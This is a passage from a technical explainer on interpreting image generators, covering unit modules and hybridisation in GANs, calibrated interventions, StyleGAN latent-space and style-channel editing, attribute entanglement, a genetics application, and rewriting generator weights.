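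$$R = R_U \times R_{\text{rest}},$$

which means that every state of the group can occur with every state of the rest. In the example with one shared entry, R is only the diagonal of a square, while the product on the right is the whole square.

Units without common ancestors always form modules, and units with common ancestors sometimes do too. For example, if a = z₁ + z₂ and b = z₁ − z₂, and z₁ and z₂ can each take any value, every pair (a, b) still occurs. Modules also don't have to be statistically independent. Long hair may usually accompany one face shape in the generated portraits, as long as every combination can occur.

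In a standard convolutional generator, the first layer combines all the entries of the latent vector z, so units in later layers share nearly all their ancestors. This makes exact modules unlikely. In the smaller of the two face GANs that Besserve and colleagues tested, z has 150 entries, so the reachable states of any layer form a set of at most 150 dimensions. For a group of units to be an exact module, this set must be the product of the group's states and the remaining units' states, so the dimensions of those two parts can add up to at most 150. But 20 units with 8-by-8 maps hold 1,280 numbers, which will usually vary in all 150 directions of z. The remaining units usually will too, so the product would need 300 dimensions. An exact module is possible only if training has made both the group and the remaining units unresponsive to part of z, so the modules in trained generators are probably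 approximate.

### Values outside the normal range

Unit a does sometimes take the value zero, but some interventions use values that never occur. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, which studies networks that compress an example into a few latent numbers and then reconstruct it from them. An existing test sweeps one latent number from −3 to 3 and records how much the reconstruction changes. If that number normally has a variance of 0.01, its standard deviation is 0.1, so the sweep ends 30 standard deviations from the usual value. (Roy and colleagues give 300, which seems to be a mistake.) The change recorded there mostly reflects how the network extrapolates.

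Their correction is to sweep three standard deviations to either side of the mean. If the output changes by J for each unit of change in the latent number, and σ is that number's standard deviation, the average effects are

$$\text{fixed sweep: } \tfrac{3}{2}\,|J|, \qquad \text{calibrated sweep: } \tfrac{3}{2}\,\sigma\,|J| .$$

The fixed sweep therefore overstates the effect by a factor of 1/σ, which is tenfold when σ is 0.1.

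In a GAN, the designer chooses the distribution of z, so the same problem mostly arises at the internal units. In one of the church experiments, Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units to values that each unit exceeds only 1 per cent of the time. If the units were independent, all 20 would exceed those values together in one image out of 10⁴⁰. Door units tend to be active together, so the true frequency must be far higher, but nobody has reported it. Calibrating each unit separately wouldn't solve the problem, because the sky and the ground in the earlier example also had normal values individually.

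Effects measured in one range may not hold in another. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that, in small text models, the effects of ablations on ordinary inputs correlated only weakly with their effects on unusual ones.

### Swapping units between two images

Besserve and colleagues avoid out-of-range values by taking every value from a real run of the generator. They call the procedure hybridisation, and it has three steps:

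1. Draw two latent vectors, z₁ and z₂, and generate an image from each.
2. Choose a group U of units in one layer. Keep the activation maps of U from the second run and the maps of all other units from the first.
3. Combine the two sets of maps into one state of the layer, and run the rest of the generator on it.

The result is

$$x_{\text{hybrid}} = f\bigl(r_U(z_2),\; r_{\text{rest}}(z_1)\bigr).$$

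If U carries the hair and little else, the hybrid shows the first person with the second person's hair. The procedure needs no labels or segmentation network.

The values inside U occurred together in a real run, so no unit is out of range and no combination within the group is new. But the generator may be unable to produce those values together with the values outside U. In the two-unit example, copying the value of a from a picture with z = 0.3 into one with z = 0.8 gives (0.3, 0.8). This is closer to a normal state than (0, 0.8), but the generator can't produce it either. Hybridisation is certain to be faithful only if U is a module, which is what the experimenter wants to find out. A direct test would be to search for a latent vector that gives the hybrid image. Besserve and colleagues instead relied on how the hybrids looked and on FID.

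### Influence maps and groups of units

To find candidate groups, Besserve and colleagues first swap each unit on its own, for many random pairs of latent vectors, and average the change at every pixel:

$$\text{IM}(U) = \underset{z_1,\,z_2}{\text{average}}\; \bigl|\, f\bigl(r_U(z_2), r_{\text{rest}}(z_1)\bigr) - G(z_1) \,\bigr| .$$

Without the absolute value, a swap that brightens a pixel by 40 in one image and darkens it by 40 in another would have an average effect of zero. Averaging over the three colours then gives the unit's influence map, a grey picture that is light where the unit affects the image.

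The next step groups units with similar maps. The program smooths each map, sets the top quarter of its pixels to 1 and the rest to 0, and writes each map as one row of a matrix M. It then looks for two matrices without negative entries whose product is close to M:

$$M \approx W\,T .$$

The experimenter chooses K, the number of templates. Each row of T is a template picture, and W holds the amount of each template in each unit's map. This technique is called non-negative matrix factorisation. Each unit belongs to the group whose template contributes most to its map.

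An influence map shows where a unit has an effect but not what it draws there. This difference hardly matters for portraits, because the photographs in CelebA, the collection of celebrity faces used here, are cropped so that eyes, hair and background fall in roughly the same places. Church doors vary more in position, so the average map of a door unit would probably cover much of the picture.

### Three groups for a face

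The clearest groups came from a β-VAE, which is not a GAN but a variational autoencoder with an adjustable penalty that pushes its latent numbers towards independence. With K = 3, one group affected the background, one the face and one the hair. When Besserve and colleagues swapped the face group, the second person's features appeared in the first picture, but the first person's hair stayed.

To check whether three groups was a sensible choice, they divided the influence maps at random into thirds and ran the clustering twice, each time on two thirds, so that the two runs shared one third of the maps. With three groups, the two runs gave the same label to more than 90 per cent of the shared maps. With four groups, agreement dropped considerably. Clustering with k-means, a more common method, was less consistent.

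This tests the clustering within one trained network, whose layers have at most 64 units each. It doesn't show that a second training run would give the same three groups. It also doesn't show that the groups are modules, because units can have similar maps without being free to vary independently of the other units.

The GANs gave less tidy results. In a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, three groups again seemed the most stable choice. One group combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, another covered the rest of the face, and the third covered the hair and background at the sides of the picture. Besserve and colleagues acknowledge that these groups correspond less well to meaningful parts, although the hybrids still looked good. In BEGAN, which produced larger and better faces from more tightly cropped photographs, one group covered the hair, another the mouth, nose and eye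 contours, and the third the eyelids and face shape.

Swapping a group of units in one layer of BEGAN had little visible effect. Besserve and colleagues had to swap units from the same group in two successive layers, the fifth and the sixth. They attributed this to the larger number of layers. A more specific reading is that information about hair also reaches the pixels by routes outside the hair group of layer 6, so that group is not the only cause of the hair. Swapping the hair units in layer 6 overrides any effect layer 5 would have had on them. The swap in layer 5 can then add something only through the other units of layer 6 or through connections that bypass layer 6, which BEGAN has.

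Swapping parts changed FID little. With the FID between real photographs and unaltered BEGAN faces scaled to 1, the three sets of hybrids scored 1.02, 1.14 and 1.16 against the photographs, and 0.04 to 0.10 against the unaltered faces. These figures rule out widespread damage to the images, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness because a swap that changed nothing would get the best score. FID could also easily miss hybrids whose parts are each common but never occur together.

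### Koalas and teddy bears

Besserve and colleagues then tried BigGAN, which generates images of a requested class after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their version had 12 blocks of four convolutional layers each, and they again had to swap units in two successive layers. Mixing a cock with an ostrich produced a similar bird against a changed background. Mixing a koala with a teddy bear produced a teddy bear in a tree in one case, and in another an animal with a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour, in a room with a wooden surface.

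In BigGAN, every block also receives the latent vector and the class label directly. After a swap, the later blocks still use a latent vector and label of their own, so the swapped layers don't fully determine the picture and the formula x = f(r) no longer applies as it stands.

An intervention that produces a hybrid, such as a teddy bear in a tree, is unfaithful if BigGAN would never draw that picture by itself. Besserve and colleagues wanted such pictures to test whether image classifiers rely on the background. But an experimenter who wants to know why the generator made a particular image needs interventions that keep the generator in its normal range.

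The classifier test was also ambiguous. Four classifiers judged three hybrids that Besserve and colleagues describe as roughly teddy bears in a koala's surroundings. All four labelled the first a koala, and they split two against two on each of the others. These answers may show that some classifiers depend on the background, or that the swapped units carried part of the koala along with the tree.

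### When clustering finds the true groups

Besserve and colleagues prove that their clustering recovers the right groups in a simplified generator. Each of K independent latent numbers Z_k, drawn from a uniform distribution, feeds its own group of units V_k, and the image is a sum of what the groups contribute:

$$V_k = S(H_k Z_k), \qquad Y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} W^k V_k ,$$

where S is an increasing function and H_k and W^k hold random weights. All units in a group affect the same set of pixels, and each group has at least one pixel that no other group affects. For a simple scene with an object and a background, the second condition means that the border of the picture never belongs to the object and the centre never belongs to the background. Under these assumptions, the groups are modules with probability 1, and factorising the matrix of influence maps identifies them uniquely.

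The generators in the experiments don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Their first layer mixes the latent numbers, so the groups share ancestors. Several nonlinear layers follow the chosen one, and the groups' contributions interact there instead of adding up. In the proof, a pixel belongs to a unit's map if the unit affects it at all, whereas in the experiments the program always keeps the quarter of the pixels with the largest effects. Besserve and colleagues also report maps that spread over the areas of several groups. The theorem explains why the method could work, but the evidence that it works comes from the hybrids.

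A newer result allows concepts to depend on one another. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, start from the observation that a bicycle is more than a pair of wheels, a frame and handlebars, because the parts must also fit together. In their model, the concept "bicycle" selects the arrangements of parts that count as one. They prove that, under certain conditions, each learned concept corresponds to a single true one:

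$$\hat Z_i = h_i\bigl(Z_{\pi(i)}\bigr),$$

where π reorders the concepts and each h_i is a reversible function. One condition is that concepts and independent noise together determine the image, and that the image in turn determines them. Another is sparsity, meaning that each concept connects directly to only a few others. Kong and colleagues regard sparsity as a form of causal minimality, the principle that the simplest causal model consistent with the data is the true one.

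They apply sparsity constraints to text-to-image diffusion models and extract graphs of concepts, with abstract concepts at the noisy steps and fine detail at the later ones. Nobody can verify from a trained network that the process behind real photographs is sparse in the sense the theorem requires. The theorem is also about the concepts that gave rise to the data, while component attribution is about the parts of one generator, which may not correspond to those concepts.

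### The same test without a discriminator

The β-VAE learned by reconstructing photographs and had no discriminator. Its units still formed groups, and these matched nameable parts of a portrait better than the DCGAN's did. This kind of organisation therefore does not require adversarial training. If swapping one group also disturbs another part of the face, that alone is no reason to attribute the disturbance to adversarial training.

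The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of the contest, because it involved only one network of each kind, and the two differed in latent vector length and layer width as well as in the objective. The less meaningful groups in the DCGAN could come from any of these differences, or from chance. Testing for an effect would require training several generators of the same design, some with a discriminator and some without.

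Both networks used stacked convolutional layers and learned from the same aligned portraits. These similarities more likely explain the groups they have in common. Roy and colleagues provide some evidence that the data matter. Across 75 training runs, variational autoencoders had about 50 per cent lower modularity on tables of data than on images. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object, while neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated. However, Roy and colleagues' figure can't be compared directly with the results of swapping units, because they measure modularity by how selectively latent numbers respond to groups of input features.

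Diffusion models, whose standard training also has no discriminator, allow a test closer to hybridisation. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about an image from the activations inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They generated pairs of images from the same noise, using prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red door and a blue door. They used gradients of the language model's answers to score each of 1,375 components for its contribution to the attribute. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring components in one run with the same components' outputs from the other run.

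Replacing the top four components changed the attribute in 56 per cent of cases, and replacing the top 32 changed it in 86 per cent. Replacing 32 random components changed it in 12.5 per cent. Because the paired runs share their noise and nearly all of their prompt, the copied values fit their new surroundings better than values from an unrelated image would. The success rate doesn't measure whether the rest of the picture stayed the same. A component in the first block also scored highly for every attribute tested, so the components that matter for a door's colour are not a module for that colour. Yamamoto and colleagues also caution that they studied a single model and used a language model to judge the images without checking its verdicts against human ones.

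### An image as a sum of regional patterns

Groups of whole units may be the wrong pieces to look for, since one unit can contribute to several parts of a picture. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Regional Primitives for Image Generation*, instead split the full state f of a BigGAN layer into a baseline f₀, the average state over many images, and a number of added patterns:

$$f = f_0 + \Delta f_1 + \Delta f_2 + \dots + \Delta f_m .$$

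Each pattern may involve every unit in the layer but should affect only certain regions of the image. To find the patterns, the program first takes every set of regions and computes the smallest departure from the baseline that still reproduces that set. It then works out which part of each departure the regions share.

Suppose there are two regions and a single activation with a baseline of 0. Region 1 alone needs a value of 3, region 2 alone needs 4, and both together need 5. The pattern for region 1 only is 5 − 4 = 1, the pattern for region 2 only is 5 − 3 = 2, and the shared pattern is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. Region 1 then gets 1 + 2 = 3, region 2 gets 2 + 2 = 4, and the three patterns add up to 5. Chen and colleagues call this an OR relationship, because the generator needs the shared pattern to draw either region.

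The sums would come out right for any starting numbers, so they are not evidence about how BigGAN works. In the experiments, which test other claims, most entries in the patterns were close to zero. In the printed examples, adding every pattern assigned to other regions left the target region almost unreconstructed, while adding the patterns assigned to the target region gradually restored it.

The method covers only part of an image at a time. Chen and colleagues divided each image into 36 cells and analysed nine of them, which gives 512 sets of regions. Analysing all 36 would give about 69 billion. They acknowledge that their theory does not ensure that the patterns stay within the range of states that latent vectors produce, and they leave the search for matching latent vectors to future work. It is therefore still unclear whether adding or removing a pattern is a faithful intervention.

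### Building separable parts into a generator

Instead of searching a trained network for parts, researchers could train one that has them. Yang (2026) argues for this in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, a position paper about language models. Yang wants a model's computation to pass through several checkpoints that people can read and alter because, in Yang's view, tools applied after training are better at explaining behaviour than correcting it. The rest of the network would stay opaque, since it could hold far fewer concepts if every direction in it had to stand for just one.

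One of Yang's requirements is that the output must depend on the checkpoints, so that changing one always affects what follows. The units of an ordinary GAN meet this requirement, because forcing a unit changes the input to every later layer. But the new combination of values may be one that the generator never produces on its own. A checkpoint that is safe to alter would also have to be a module, or close to one.

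Li, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Networks*, had already tried to train a GAN with separable parts. They continued training a BigGAN and a StyleGAN, both of which generate faces, with an extra loss on one middle layer. The program sorts the layer's units into 24 groups by the similarity of their activation maps. The loss pushes each unit to be active in the same places as its own group and in different places from the other groups. Nobody labels the parts of the face. In the paper's breakdown, the layer's 512 units ended up representing 11 different parts.

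Swapping one group's maps between two images then swapped a mouth, a nose or the hair. Li and colleagues asked ten volunteers to pick, from four images, the one the swapped part came from. For mouths, they were right 83.6 per cent of the time with the modified StyleGAN and 89.6 per cent with the modified BigGAN, compared with 56.0 per cent for the better of two earlier editing methods and 25 per cent expected from guessing. With the modified StyleGAN, the average squared change per pixel outside the mouth was also only 6 per cent of the change inside it, compared with 19 per cent for the better earlier method.

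These tests don't include the same exchange in the original StyleGAN and BigGAN, so they can't show how much of the separation comes from the new loss. Locality is also a weaker property than being a module, because a new mouth can leave every other pixel unchanged and still be one that the generator would never have produced on that face.

The separation reduced image quality. FID rose by 46 per cent for StyleGAN, from 12.86 to 18.81, and by 36 per cent for BigGAN, from 41.81 to 56.74, although Li and colleagues describe the loss of realism as slight. They also adjusted the latent vectors to make the layer's maps more probable under a learned model of realistic ones. The printed examples look better afterwards, but FID rose slightly again, to 19.42 and 57.72.

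Further training also changes the weights, so the same latent vector may no longer give the same picture. If the original generator drew a church with a door halfway up its tower, the groups in the retrained generator could show how it makes doors, but not which units in the original produced that door.

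## Smiles, glasses and hair in StyleGAN portraits

Ablation and hybridisation force units to new values in the middle of a generator. Portrait-editing tools usually act earlier, on the numbers from which the generator computes those values. When someone moves a slider, the face smiles, gains glasses or gets grey hair. Much of this work uses StyleGAN, a generator that offers several places to intervene. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced it in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, without changing the discriminator's design or the loss.

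### From z to w to styles

In a Progressive GAN, the latent vector z enters only at the first layer. In StyleGAN, an eight-layer mapping network first converts the 512 entries of z into an intermediate vector w, which also has 512 entries. The image starts as a learned 4 by 4 grid, the same for every portrait, and passes through 18 convolutional layers, two for each resolution up to 1024 by 1024. All differences between portraits come from w, except for details such as the position of single hairs, which random noise determines.

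Each layer has its own learned formula that converts w into "styles", a scale y_s and a shift y_b for every unit. The layer standardises the activation map x of unit i and then applies the two numbers:

$$x_i \;\longmapsto\; y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i-\mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i},$$

where μ and σ are the map's mean and standard deviation. An activation one standard deviation above its map's mean becomes y_s + y_b, whatever its original size. Standardising also erases the effect of earlier styles on the map's mean and spread, so each style governs only one convolution before the next one overrides it. The same two numbers apply at every position in the map. A style can therefore change the hair alone only if the unit it adjusts affects the hair alone.

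Copying styles from one portrait to another shows what different layers control. Copying them at the 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 layers transfers pose, face shape and glasses. Copying them at the next two resolutions transfers smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open, and copying them at the remaining layers mainly transfers colours and fine texture.

This resembles hybridisation, but StyleGAN is trained for it. For 90 per cent of training images, one latent vector supplies the styles up to a random layer and a second supplies the rest, so the discriminator also evaluates mixed portraits. When Karras and colleagues mixed two latent vectors in finished generators, FID rose from 4.42 to 8.22 without this training and only from 4.40 to 5.11 with it. In this case, the images given to the discriminator did affect how well the generator works when its parts are recombined.

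### A direction from labelled faces

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, look for a direction in latent space along which faces gain a chosen attribute. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Generate 500,000 faces and score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses, using a classifier trained on labelled celebrity photographs.
2. For one attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
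3. Fit a flat boundary between the latent vectors of the two groups, using 70 per cent of them and saving the rest for testing.
4. Take the vector n of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary, and edit a face by changing z to z + αn.

The method assumes that the attribute's score f is proportional to the distance from the boundary:

$$f(G(z)) = \lambda\, n^{\mathsf T} z .$$

A step of size α then raises the score by λα. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), an earlier version of the same work, reports that the boundaries for a Progressive GAN classified at least 95.6 per cent of the test faces correctly, but those faces were chosen to be clear cases. On 480,000 unselected faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3 per cent for age to 90.3 per cent for pose. Some of the shortfall may come from the classifier's mistakes on ambiguous faces, but a flat boundary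 probably misses part of how z determines age.

Long steps also produce faces that no longer look like the original person once the absolute value of nᵀz exceeds 5. When z follows a normal distribution, values that large occur less than once in a million draws.

In StyleGAN, an experimenter can instead find an attribute's direction in w and apply it at only some layers. Applying the gender edit at every layer raised the gender score by 0.45, and applying it only at layers 2 and 3 (counting from 0) raised it by 0.44. The age score rose by 0.54 when every layer received the edit, but by no more than 0.23 when any one group of layers did. The glasses score rose by 0.41 with the edit at all layers, 0.23 with layers 0 and 1 alone, and 0.28 with layers 2 and 3 alone. These figures narrow down where an edit takes effect, though not to particular units.

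### A direction from the spread of w

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, search without labels. They draw a million latent vectors, run them through the mapping network and apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the resulting w vectors. PCA finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For StyleGAN, this takes about two minutes on a desktop computer. An edit is

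$$w' = w + Vx,$$

where the columns of V are the components and x holds the slider settings. Somebody then tries the sliders and names what each one does.

In a StyleGAN2 portrait generator, the first 100 of the 512 components account for 85 per cent of the variance and nearly all the visible detail of a face. Large changes of viewpoint and layout appear only in the first 20. The first component mainly changes how masculine or feminine the face looks, while the second mixes this with head rotation. Applying the second component at only the first three layers mostly just rotates the head. Another component changes hair colour when applied at layers 7 and 8.

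PCA does not use information about what the picture shows. If the true directions for rotation and gender are not at right angles in the space of w vectors, no set of perpendicular axes can match both. Restricting an edit to certain layers helps because it adds a second way to separate rotation from gender.

### A single style channel

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) adjust one style number at a time. StyleGAN2 has one style number per unit, which strengthens or weakens that unit's contribution to the next convolution, so the method closely resembles ablation. A 1024 by 1024 generator has 9,088 style numbers. None of the 3,040 in the blocks that convert activation maps into colours had a local effect. The other 6,048 act on the layers that produce the face.

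Wu and colleagues looked for channels that affect one region by computing how strongly each pixel responds to a small change in each channel, then comparing the most responsive area with a segmentation of the face. They kept a channel if it matched the same region in most of 1,000 portraits and matched its second most common region at most half as often. This left 1,871 channels, more than a third of them for clothes and about a fifth for hair. Using the same test, they found 913 channels in a generator of cars and 421 in one of bedrooms.

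A second search starts from example faces that share an attribute, such as grey hair. For each example, the program measures how far a channel lies from its average over all generated faces, in standard deviations. Call this number δ. The channel's relevance is

$$\theta = \frac{|\text{mean of } \delta \text{ over the examples}|}{\text{standard deviation of } \delta \text{ over the examples}} .$$

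If grey-haired faces average 3 on two channels, with a spread of 1 on the first and 3 on the second, θ is 3 for the first channel but only 1 for the second, because the second is not consistently high when hair is grey.

Wu and colleagues used 1,000 examples per attribute and inspected the 30 channels with the highest θ. For 16 of 26 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute on its own. In 14 of those 16 cases, the channel with the highest θ was one of the controls. Grey hair had only one control, while hairstyles such as bangs had several, each producing a different style. They found none for the other ten attributes, which included "young" and "chubby". Far fewer examples may be enough, because with 20 examples, and the search limited to channels active in the right part of the face, the top five channels included a known control more than 92 per cent of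 the time for each of the three attributes tested.

Wu and colleagues compared the three methods by making edits of equal strength, as judged by a classifier for the target attribute, and measuring the average change in the scores of other attributes. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, the single-channel edits changed the other attributes least at every strength. The comparison included only attributes for which all three methods had a control, so it left out those that a single channel could not change cleanly.

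### Adding glasses without adding years

In the Progressive GAN that Shen and colleagues studied, adding glasses raised the age score considerably. This is entanglement, in which changing one feature also changes others. The cosine of the angle between the glasses and age directions was 0.38. It would be 0 if the directions were perpendicular.

Suppose z had only two entries, with the age direction at n_a = (1, 0) and the glasses direction at n_g = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Moving a face two steps along n_g adds (1.2, 1.6) to z. The age score depends only on the first entry, so it rises by 1.2λ_a, even though the edit was meant only to add glasses.

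The remedy is to subtract the glasses direction's projection on the age direction:

$$n_g - (n_g^{\mathsf T} n_a)\,n_a = (0.6,\,0.8) - 0.6\,(1,\,0) = (0,\,0.8).$$

Two steps along the new direction add (0, 1.6) to z, which does not change the age score. The glasses score rises by 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 times λ_g, compared with 2λ_g for the original edit. Matching the original rise requires adding 2.5 to the second entry. The corrected edit therefore moves z by 2.5 instead of 2, pushing it further from its usual range.

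The subtraction works only if the age score is linear in z and the fitted age direction is correct. If the true age direction were (0.96, 0.28), about 16 degrees away, the corrected edit would still raise the age score by 0.28 × 2.5λ_a = 0.7λ_a. The uncorrected edit would raise it by 1.6λ_a, so the subtraction would remove only a little over half of the ageing. The subtraction also prevents changes only in the attributes someone has thought to subtract. In the portraits that Shen and colleagues print, adding glasses also changed the apparent gender until they subtracted the gender direction too.

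For the Progressive GAN, the linear assumption is fairly accurate. If scores are linear and z is normal, the correlation between two attributes across random faces should equal the cosine between their directions. For age and glasses, the correlation was 0.35 and the cosine was 0.38. For gender and glasses, the correlation was 0.47 and the cosine was 0.52.

Ageing a face in the same generator barely added glasses, even though the cosine between n_g and n_a is the same in either order. A step α along n_g changes the age score by λ_a α n_gᵀn_a, and the same step along n_a changes the glasses score by λ_g α n_gᵀn_a, so the two effects differ if λ_a and λ_g do. Each λ depends partly on how the classifier scales its scores, so the asymmetry is weak evidence that the generator makes age depend on glasses and not the reverse.

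In StyleGAN's w space, the subtraction doesn't help because the age and glasses directions are already almost perpendicular, so the projection is close to zero. Making a face older still added glasses, which shows that perpendicular directions don't guarantee independent control. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* attributes the added glasses to an age direction that already includes them. If the glasses score were linear in w, a step perpendicular to its direction could not change it. So either the score isn't linear or the fitted direction is wrong, and Shen and colleagues suggest trying a non-linear classifier.

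### Photographs, latent space and classifier

The training photographs are an obvious source of entanglement. Shen and colleagues found that age, gender and glasses correlate in the celebrity photographs about as strongly as in the generated faces. Smiling and gender correlate in FFHQ, the 70,000 Flickr portraits on which Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN, but not in the celebrity photographs.

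A generator that matches its training data has to reproduce correlations such as the one between age and glasses. It could do so with a separate control for each, by setting both high together more often than would happen by chance. The correlation in the training photographs therefore explains why older faces in the output often wear glasses, but not why editing one attribute also changes the other.

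The geometry of the latent space can explain this. Karras and colleagues give the example of a training set without long-haired men. The latent vector z follows the same normal distribution whatever the training set, so it has no gap where the missing combination would be. The generator has to bend the relation between z and the features so that no z produces a long-haired man. Moving z in a straight line towards longer hair may then also change the person's apparent gender. The vectors w need not follow any fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending.

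To test this, Karras and colleagues fitted a flat boundary for each of 40 attributes and measured how much uncertainty about the attributes remained, with lower scores being better. A traditional generator scored 10.78. One trained with a mapping network in front scored 6.52 for w but 170.29 for z. These two scores come from the same trained generator and the same photographs, so correlations in the data cannot explain the gap. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in StyleGAN2. On a scale where 1 means that each number captures at most one attribute, z scored 0.31, w scored 0.54 and the style channels scored 0.75.

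The classifier is a third source. If it has learned to associate glasses with age, it will give a higher age score to a face with glasses even when the skin has not changed. Part of the apparent ageing would then be a measurement error. The error would also tilt the fitted age direction towards glasses, because too many of the faces rated oldest would wear them. One way to check is to add the same glasses to photographs of people of known age and see whether the score rises.

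The classifier can't be the only source of entanglement, since GANSpace finds its directions without one and they are still entangled. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, which Härkönen and colleagues plausibly trace to marketing photographs. The mixture of head rotation and gender is harder to trace to the data. Karras and colleagues trained the first StyleGAN on mirrored as well as original portraits, so every portrait of a man facing left had a copy facing right. If StyleGAN2 was trained the same way, turning left or right cannot correlate with gender in the data. The mixture would then have to come from the geometry of the latent space or from PCA's perpendicular axes.

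### Edits that the generator does not carry out

Training data also limit which edits are possible. In *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) studied edits that imitate camera movements and changes of colour tone. Härkönen and colleagues found comparable directions for zooming and shifting the picture in BigGAN. They found no direction that shifts the face sideways in the StyleGAN2 portrait generator, and attribute this to the careful alignment of the training portraits.

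The limit is not sharp. The Progressive GAN produced faces in near profile, although its training set contained few of them. It could not turn adults into children, but StyleGAN could after training on the more varied FFHQ portraits.

Some edits work on one face and not on another. A slider that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on a child, and a make-up slider did little to male faces. Sliders for masculinity and age worked together in every combination except the one for a masculine little boy.

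Härkönen and colleagues also found that the principal components vary almost independently across random w vectors. Ordinary runs must therefore often combine a masculine setting with a childlike one, at least when neither is extreme. The restriction seems to lie in how the later layers use w, not in which w they receive. This is better evidence for a learned rule than the experiment in which a door failed to appear in the sky, because the mixture of values forced there may never have occurred naturally.

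### Controlling a feature and explaining it

A successful edit shows that moving along a direction is enough to change a feature, given the rest of the portrait, but not that the generator relies on that direction when it makes an unedited image.

Many directions pass the test. In the two-entry example, a step along the age direction also raises the glasses score, 60 per cent as much as an equal step along the glasses direction. Any direction less than 90 degrees from n_g adds glasses if the step is long enough. In real generators, a fitted direction, a principal component and a single style channel can each change the apparent gender of a face.

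These three findings may describe one mechanism at different stages, because the style channels are computed from w. An experimenter could test this by moving w along the fitted gender direction while holding the gender channel fixed. If the face still changed, the direction must also act through other channels.

The edits also differ in how close they stay to the generator's normal operation. Changing z always stays within it, because any z is a valid input. Changing w can depart from it, since the mapping network may never produce the new value. Changing a single style channel is even more likely to depart from it. All 9,088 style numbers depend on the same 512 entries of w, so changing one and holding the other 9,087 fixed will almost always give a combination that no w produces.

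When Wu and colleagues reconstructed real photographs, fitting the style numbers directly gave the most accurate copies, but editing those copies produced more unnatural results than editing copies fitted in w. They suggest the fitted styles lay outside the range of images the generator produces. So the method with the cleanest control may also be the least informative about how the generator makes an ordinary portrait.

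The relevance score θ supplies some of the missing evidence, because it comes from unedited faces. A high θ for grey hair means that the channel takes a consistent value when the generator produces grey hair. But θ is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the shift is. If grey-haired faces average 0.3 standard deviations above the overall mean on a channel, with a spread of 0.1, θ is also 3, yet many dark-haired faces would lie that far above the mean too. A more direct test would take unedited grey-haired portraits, return the channel to its average, and count how often the grey disappears. If the grey usually stayed, that would suggest the channel can turn hair grey but isn't the usual cause, though other channels might be compensating for the change, as spare units can after an ablation.

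For some purposes, it is enough to control an attribute without knowing how the generator normally produces it. Edited faces can be used to test other software, for example, as long as each edit leaves the rest of the face alone, so that any difference in the software's response is due to the edited attribute. Shen and colleagues used a face-recognition network to compare original and edited faces from the Progressive GAN. On a scale from 0 to 1, the faces were 0.24 apart after a smile edit, 0.55 after a glasses edit and 0.61 after a gender edit. They read this as a sign of how sensitive identity is to each attribute. But the glasses edit also made faces look older, and an age edit alone moved them 0.53 apart, so it is impossible to say how much of the 0.55 was due to the glasses.

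### From sliders to genes

*Bridging the Genotype-Phenotype Gap with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies latent directions to genetics. Its system, AIPheno, trains a generator with a mapping network on images such as photographs of the retina. It then trains an encoder, a network that converts a real image into the generator's latent numbers. PCA or a related method finds the directions, and an image's position along a direction serves as a measured trait. Liu and colleagues test each trait for association with genetic variants. When they find an association, they use the generator to show how an image changes along that direction. Their human data cover 76,829 people and nearly 14 million genetic markers.

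One result is itself a case of entanglement. The genetic region OCA2-HERC2 is associated with both pigmentation and traits of the retinal blood vessels. Liu and colleagues conclude from the generated images that the region is linked to the vessel traits because it affects how visible the vessels are. Without the images, a geneticist might have taken the association as evidence that the region changes the vessels themselves.

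Liu and colleagues also claim that their images change only along the chosen trait while other details stay the same. The portrait experiments give reason to doubt this, because PCA directions there often changed several features at once. Liu and colleagues tested AIPheno on simulated maize roots with two traits whose genetic causes they had set. It found the right variants, and the generated images changed in the right tissue. However, each trait had its own set of variants, and the simulated changes in lighting were independent of both traits. The test therefore left out features that occur together in the training images, as age and glasses do in portraits. An entangled direction would not make a genetic association false, since the association rests on measurements of real images, but it could lead a geneticist to the wrong feature.

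## Changing a rule in the generator's weights

An ablation, an insertion or a latent edit changes the picture made from one latent vector but not the weights, so the next latent vector gives an ordinary picture unless someone intervenes again. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the stored weights of a single layer. After one such edit, a StyleGAN2 church generator drew trees on towers instead of domes for new latent vectors, without further intervention.

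An experimenter could make an ablation permanent by zeroing the same units in every run, but this would remove everything those units contribute. A weight edit can be more selective. It can change what a layer does with a dome while hardly changing what it does with a wall, even if both activate mostly the same units.

### Keys and values

A convolutional layer does the same calculation at every place in its grid. At each place, it receives one number from every unit of the previous layer. Bau and colleagues call this list of numbers a key, k. The layer's weights turn the key into a value, v, which is the pattern the layer adds to its output around that place.

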